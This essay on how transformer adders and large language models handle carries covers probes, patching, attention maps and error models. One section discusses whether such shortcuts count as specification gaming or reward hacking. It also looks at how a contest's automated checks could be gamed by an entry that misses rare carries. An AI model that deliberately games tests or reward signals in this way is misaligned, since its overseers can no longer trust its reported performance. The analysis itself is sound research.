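Another common way to study a model is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from the model's internal vectors. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a first-person account from 2026, describes probing a three-digit adder with 599,296 parameters, three layers and four heads per layer. On new examples, the probes recovered the answer digits perfectly at the positions just before the model output them. They also recovered the carries almost perfectly.

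That might seem to show that the model works out the carries there. But a linear probe can calculate a carry itself if the vector contains the digits in a simple form. Write $a_1$ and $b_1$ for the tens digits and $a_0$ and $b_0$ for the units digits. A carry leaves the tens column exactly when

$$10(a_1+b_1)+(a_0+b_0)\ge 100$$

Adding two two-digit numbers produces a carry out of the tens column when their total is at least 100. For example, 45 + 55 = 100 produces one, but 44 + 55 = 99 does not. The total is a weighted sum of the digits, and a linear probe simply compares such a sum with a threshold. A probe could therefore score 100% on carry chains even if the model had only copied the digits to the probed position and never computed a carry. The lookup-table control exposed the same risk in modular addition, where the researchers' filter produced the result they had attributed to the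 network.

The experimenter then used activation patching and found that some attention components had strong, specific effects on the answer. After settling the list of proposed mechanisms, the experimenter tested them on problems that had not been used to find them. A mechanism passed only if patching worked in both directions, left unrelated answer digits unchanged and gave the expected results in controls. Some mechanisms passed, but others that had fitted the original examples well failed on the new ones.

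The account is informal and doesn't say how many failed, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. But it shows that even an intervention can produce a misleading result if researchers search through many components and judge them on the same examples.

### What would settle a disputed reading

A complete explanation of a model should let a researcher predict how well the model does without testing it. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a standard of this kind from the Alignment Research Center, in which a researcher estimates a model's accuracy by reasoning from its structure, then compares the estimate with the actual accuracy. Predicting the one-layer adder's error rate from its lookahead is a simple example.

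Hilton's standard for full understanding is stricter because it also measures how much of the model's success would still be a coincidence if the explanation were true. The largest model that the organisation more or less fully understands by this standard has 32 parameters. Its researchers still don't fully understand a 432-parameter recurrent network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, despite substantial effort. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to explain every detail of an adder with hundreds of thousands of parameters.

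It is easy to test whether a model uses a digit that its attention plot seems to leave out. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, the plotted attention of the one-layer adders seemed to cover only three columns, but some of them scored higher than that should allow. The sums 00445 + 00555 and 00444 + 00555 differ only in one units digit, which changes the thousands digit of the answer. If such a model gets both sums right, the reading of the plot is wrong.

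A researcher could then trace how the model gets the units digits by setting every weight outside the three columns to zero, rescaling the rest so that each row still adds up to 1, and running the model again. If accuracy on random five-digit sums falls to about 98.65%, the limit for a lookahead of two, the faint weights were probably carrying the missing information. If accuracy doesn't fall, the information is arriving some other way, and the researcher could next test the answer digits already written.

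## Whether these shortcuts are specification gaming, and whether larger models have them

The one-layer adder fails on long carry chains, although its designers wanted an adder that handles them. Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on the term's definition. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) apply it to behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

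### The case for calling it gaming

An adder with a lookahead of three seems to fit this definition. Its trainers want it to learn column addition but reward right answers on sampled sums, and it gets 99.7% of ten-digit sums right without learning column addition. The definition doesn't require the model to know what it is doing. Krakovna and colleagues blame such behaviour on a badly specified task, not on a flaw in the learning algorithm. They count the training environment as part of the specification, so an adder's specification would include how often long carry chains appear in its training data.

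Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe the same pattern more broadly in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell stars from moons on pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed because it had learned positions rather than shapes.

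They classify decision rules by which tests the rules pass, and the resulting categories are much the same as memorisation, shortcut and intended algorithm. In their scheme, a shortcut fails only on data that differ systematically from the training examples. A test made up entirely of long carry chains would expose an adder that checks too few columns.

### The case against

The star-and-moon network lost nothing in training by ignoring shape, but an adder that drops carries has a higher loss whenever a long chain of carries comes up. The intended algorithm would therefore score better on the objective that the adder is supposed to be gaming. On this view, the adder is an unfinished approximation, much as Charton regards the models that learned only the common divisors.

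This objection gets weaker as the lookahead gets longer. Two million random ten-digit sums would probably include none that a lookahead of seven would get wrong. An adder with that lookahead could get every training sum right, and its training data would favour learning full carrying no more than the pictures favoured learning shapes.

Another objection is that nothing in the adder represents the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes models that learn to exploit a faulty reward during training from deployed models that exploit flaws in their assigned task. A small adder can't do the latter, because its input is only digits and symbols and doesn't describe a task or a score. But this rules out only deliberate cheating, and the robot arm presumably had no concept of a test either.

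### What separates the cases

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, formally define a proxy (the score that training maximises) as unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Accuracy on random sums meets this condition among adders that differ only in lookahead, because each extra column of lookahead raises both the score and the number of carry chains the adder can handle. Accuracy fails the condition for Charton's base-1000 models if the goal is to recognise as many divisors as possible, because the more accurate model recognised fewer.

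*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a result is reward hacking only if the optimised system does worse on the true goal than some baseline. One example is a traffic system that leaves cars waiting indefinitely on an on-ramp, which is worse than ordinary human driving. If the baseline is the untrained network, none of the arithmetic models meets this definition, because all of them got better at arithmetic.

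What fixes the failure also helps show whether it is specification gaming. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), fixing a flawed reward generally means changing what the system is rewarded for. The equivalent change for the one-layer adder was to add more long chains to the training data. That didn't help, but adding a second layer did.

| Case | Would the intended solution score higher in training? | What repairs it |
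|---|---|---|
| One-layer adder | yes | a second layer |
| Common-divisor models | yes, slightly | more examples of rare divisors |
| Ten-digit adder with a lookahead of seven | probably not | long chains in the training data, if the model has room for the full rule |
| Robot arm | no | a reward that also checks how the blocks are placed |

The one-layer adder is therefore a poor example of specification gaming, since changing its objective didn't fix it. The common-divisor models are closer to it, because their training data provided little signal for learning the rest of the task. An adder trained without any counterexamples to its shortcut would be closer still. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to divide it.

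### Contestants who know the test

The people and AI agents who build contest entries do know how the judges will score them. AdderBoard grew out of an experiment in which Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest transformer that could add ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced a model with 6,080 parameters that scored 100%, and Codex produced one with 1,644 parameters that scored 99.04%.

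Nothing suggests that Codex cheated, but its result shows an incentive created by the ranking rules. Above 99% accuracy, only size affects the ranking, so a contestant could rank higher with a smaller model that gets rare carries wrong. Doing so knowingly would be specification gaming in the full sense. The leading entries on Papailiopoulos's lists all have perfect scores, so the smallest models didn't gain their places this way.

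The contest rules target more blatant tricks. Papailiopoulos requires that "the model does the work, not the code", which excludes programs that pair the digits or track the carry outside the network. The test is whether the same code could perform a different task with different weights. Contestants may choose their own input format, as long as it doesn't encode the answer.

Paradigm asks for a single Python file that builds the model, turns two numbers into tokens and turns the model's output back into a number. Seven automatic checks then look for stored answers and other ways round the task:

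| What Paradigm checks | What this could catch |
|---|---|
| The model has a self-attention layer | a network that isn't a transformer |
| Changing a later token doesn't affect an earlier prediction | a model that uses tokens it shouldn't have yet |
| The prompt has at most 35 tokens, all from the declared vocabulary | extra information in an oversized prompt |
| The same two numbers always produce the same prompt | an encoder that changes its output between calls |
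| The decoder doesn't use global state, import modules or communicate with the encoder | a decoder that gets the sum from somewhere other than the model |
| The code doesn't access files, networks or other programs | answers fetched from elsewhere |
| The parameter count includes frozen weights and most other stored numbers | a table hidden in uncounted values |

Such checks are needed because a submission could store the answers to all 10,010 test problems in about 43 kilobytes, and Paradigm accepts files of up to a megabyte. As Paradigm describes them, the checks still seem to leave a gap. The encoder receives both numbers, so it could add them and pass the sum to a model that only copies it. Papailiopoulos's rule about input formats would forbid this.

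None of the seven checks would detect a truncated carry. An adder with a lookahead of three can have genuine attention, a legitimate encoder and decoder, and a correct parameter count. It contains no stored answers, and its code would work equally well with the weights of a perfect adder. Its weights compute some rare sums incorrectly, so only the test problems can reveal the fault, and the adder can get those sums wrong and still reach the pass mark.

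### A bag of heuristics

General-purpose language models learn arithmetic mostly as a by-product of predicting text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such models calculate answers or remember them. They studied Llama 3 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using short problems, such as 226 − 68, that the models got right.

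Nikankin and colleagues began by copying internal states between problems to find the parts that mattered. In the smaller Llama model, these were mainly feed-forward layers, along with a few attention heads that each copied information from one number or the operator to the last position. When they kept these parts and replaced everything else with averages, the model retained 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

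Nikankin and colleagues then looked at individual neurons, the units inside a feed-forward layer. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each operation. They matched 91% of the 3,200 leading neurons for each operation to a recognisable pattern. One neuron is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range. No single neuron determines that 226 − 68 is 158, but many of them raise the score of 158.

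Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems those neurons applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. In Pythia, removing 25 well-chosen neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage examined.

Nikankin and colleagues place this "bag of heuristics" between memorisation and an algorithm. It is less useful than a fixed lookahead for predicting which problems a model will get wrong. The problems their model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. The researchers had expected the model to fail on problems that few of its heuristics covered.

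Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to models that read one digit at a time. In Llama 3, 226 and the answer are each a single token, so the model never has to carry from one written digit to the next. More broadly, Dalton (2026) argues in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* that most studies in this line of research don't consider carries, and that none has found an internal state that researchers can change to alter one digit and its carry correctly while leaving the rest of the sum intact.

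### A one-column lookahead that isn't strict

Baeumel and colleagues studied carries and proposed that language models look only one column ahead. The November 2025 version of their study covers Mistral-7B, two sizes of Gemma 2 and two sizes of Llama 3. They trained probes on Mistral and Gemma 2, which write one digit at a time, to recover the units digit of the answer while the model was writing the hundreds digit. The probes were right less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

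An intervention on Gemma-2-9B supports the idea more directly. Baeumel and colleagues copied the activity of neurons associated with the tens digit from sums such as 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry, into 347 + 231, where they don't. The probability of the original hundreds digit, 5, fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8.

Llama 3 reads and writes up to three digits at a time, so six-digit sums force it to write the thousands before it reaches the hundreds. When tested on these sums, the 70-billion-parameter model got the thousands digit right in 79% of sums without carries, 67% when the hundreds produced a carry and 48% when the carry started in the tens. Accuracy dropped where predicted, but the model also got the digit wrong in about a fifth of the sums without carries, so it clearly has other problems too.

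Gemma-2-9B's scores for adding two three-digit numbers rule out a strict one-column rule. Such a rule would get at most 95.5% of first digits right on random sums, whereas the model got 98.8%, or 99.2% with a worked example in the prompt.

The sums sorted by carry type give a second reason. A model that can't use the units has to treat 246 + 155 and 256 + 142 alike, because the tens add up to 9 in both. Adding a carry more often would raise its accuracy on sums of the first kind but lower it by the same amount on the second. Its accuracies on the two kinds should therefore total no more than 100%, but they total 148% for Mistral and 174% for Gemma-2-9B.

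### A carry with noise in it

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation that fits these scores better. They gave Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, 10,000 problems that each involved adding three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and then rounds it down. With $S_n$ for the sum of the digits in column $n$, the potential for that column is

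$$\Phi_n = \frac{S_{n-1}}{10} + \frac{S_{n-2}}{100} + \frac{S_{n-3}}{1000} + \cdots$$

The whole-number part of the potential is the correct carry. For the thousands digit of 445 + 555, it is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 1, so the carry is 1. For 444 + 555, the potential is 0.999, so there is no carry. A model that estimates the potential with even a little noise will confuse these two cases.

Qwen's errors clustered where the potential was close to a whole number. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate. Adding 1 to the next column changes the potential by 0.1, twice that standard deviation, but adding 1 to the column after that changes it by only 0.01. Noise of this size therefore resembles a lookahead of one column, except that more distant columns still have a slight influence.

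The same noise can be applied to Baeumel's three-digit sums. Averaged over random units digits, it gives these predictions for the first digit of the answer when the tens add up to 9:

| Carry from the units | Predicted | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 68% | 68% | 77% | 94% |
| No | 76% | 75% | 71% | 80% |

The close match for Gemma-2-2B is partly luck, since the noise level comes from another model on a harder task, and each score comes from only 100 sums. The larger Gemma model would need less noise. It also does better when there is a carry, which noise alone doesn't explain. Baeumel and colleagues suggest it tends to add a carry when it is uncertain.

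Wen and colleagues also tested which part of the calculation caused the errors. They read the column sum and the carry from Qwen's internal state and recalculated each digit from them, which gave 86.7% accuracy. Replacing the carry with its true value raised this to 96.0%, while replacing the column sum raised it only to 90.5%. Qwen adds the columns fairly reliably, and most of the errors come from the carry.

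### Errors on longer sums

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits, with 100 problems for each length. Accuracy fell with length for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, which still made occasional mistakes when it didn't use the code or copied the result wrongly. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates may not apply to their successors.

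Close carry errors and misalignment errors together accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that totals 9 or fails to carry from one that totals 10. In a misalignment error, it shifts one number sideways before adding. Claude mostly made close carry errors, and the other two mostly misaligned the numbers. GPT-5 groups digits in threes, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

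An adder with a strict lookahead would fail every time on the same sums, and it would never miss a carry from 5 + 5 in the units. Bie and colleagues instead found that, for many models, the position of the first error was roughly what they would expect if every close carry had the same independent probability $p$ of going wrong. A sum with $n$ close carries would then come out right with probability $(1-p)^n$.

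Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reject independent errors. They argue that small inaccuracies in attention build up together over a long input until they push the model to a wrong token. In their formula, $c$ is the length of the task, $r$ is a noise rate and $q$ is the number of directions in which the error can plausibly go. For $q = 2$, the formula for accuracy reduces to

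$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

With $r$ = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 digits, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. If errors were independent and accuracy at 100 digits were still 63%, it would be 80% at 50 digits and 40% at 200, a much more gradual decline. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and it usually fitted well.

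The two studies disagree about how errors combine, but their evidence isn't directly comparable. Bie and colleagues compared positions within sums that had exactly 15 close carries, and asked the models for only the answer. Raju and Netrapalli looked at how accuracy changed with length, and let the models reason before answering.

### Algorithms in the reasoning text

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. They then prompted it, without using the word "addition", to split each number into a list of digits, follow a fixed procedure and write down every intermediate result. With this prompt, the formula fitted. This supports their suspicion only indirectly, because they didn't look inside the model.

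Written steps could give a language model a record of the carry, which a lowest-first adder gets from its earlier digits. Dalton studied this in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers have published versions from successive stages of training. The final version, trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, got 6.2 percentage points more sums right when it reasoned in writing than when it gave only the answer. The earlier versions also benefited more from its written reasoning than from their own. But the final version's gain from reasoning wasn't significantly larger than the earliest version's.

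Linear probes could recover the carries from the internal states of both versions. Dalton tried to change the carries by copying internal states between sums with opposite carries, and counted a success only if the intended digit changed and all the others stayed the same. None of the 64 attempts succeeded. A more elaborate method that learned which part of the state to swap succeeded in 12.5% of cases in the final version and 1.6% in the earliest. Baeumel and colleagues had more success with Gemma, but they measured only the hundreds digit.

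### Which findings recur at scale

Carries are the weak point in both large and small models, and sorting sums by carry type exposes it. Probes can also detect a carry in a large model when researchers can't show that the model uses it, as in the three-digit adder described earlier.

The one-layer adder's sharp cutoff does not recur in Qwen and Gemma. The adder misses every carry that starts three columns away, while the larger models get such sums wrong only some of the time. Nikankin and colleagues also found no sudden switch between methods in Pythia, whose heuristics developed gradually between 23,000 and 143,000 training steps. Misaligned digits are a problem for models that must handle numbers of any length, but most of the small adders always find each digit in the same place.

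The pattern may also be specific to addition. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that small Qwen3.5 models multiply less accurately as carrying increases, but their errors don't follow the off-by-one pattern that Wen and colleagues found in addition.

### Why attention maps are harder to use

The one-layer adder has three heads, and six rows of its attention matrix matter. Even the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 1,024 heads, and information can pass through 32 layers on its way to the answer. Showing that a digit doesn't affect the answer would require ruling out every route between them. A head in a large model may also do several unrelated jobs, as the work on HeadVis showed.

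Attention matrices show much less detail when each token holds several digits. If a head attends to the token 226, the matrix can't show whether the model uses the 6. In the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, the heads mainly move whole numbers to the last position and the feed-forward layers do the arithmetic, so the attention could look the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

When a model writes out its reasoning, information can reach the answer by more routes. Dalton blocked attention to the statement in which Olmo applied a carry, and this disrupted the answer no more than blocking a random statement. The model could probably recover the carry from the line before. When Dalton blocked that line as well, the final version made more errors than when a random pair of statements was blocked. A large attention weight on a written carry therefore doesn't show that the model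 needs it, and the model may still have the information when the weight is small.

Outside researchers can't see the attention weights of GPT-5, Claude or Gemini, so they have to work from the models' wrong answers, as Bie and colleagues did.
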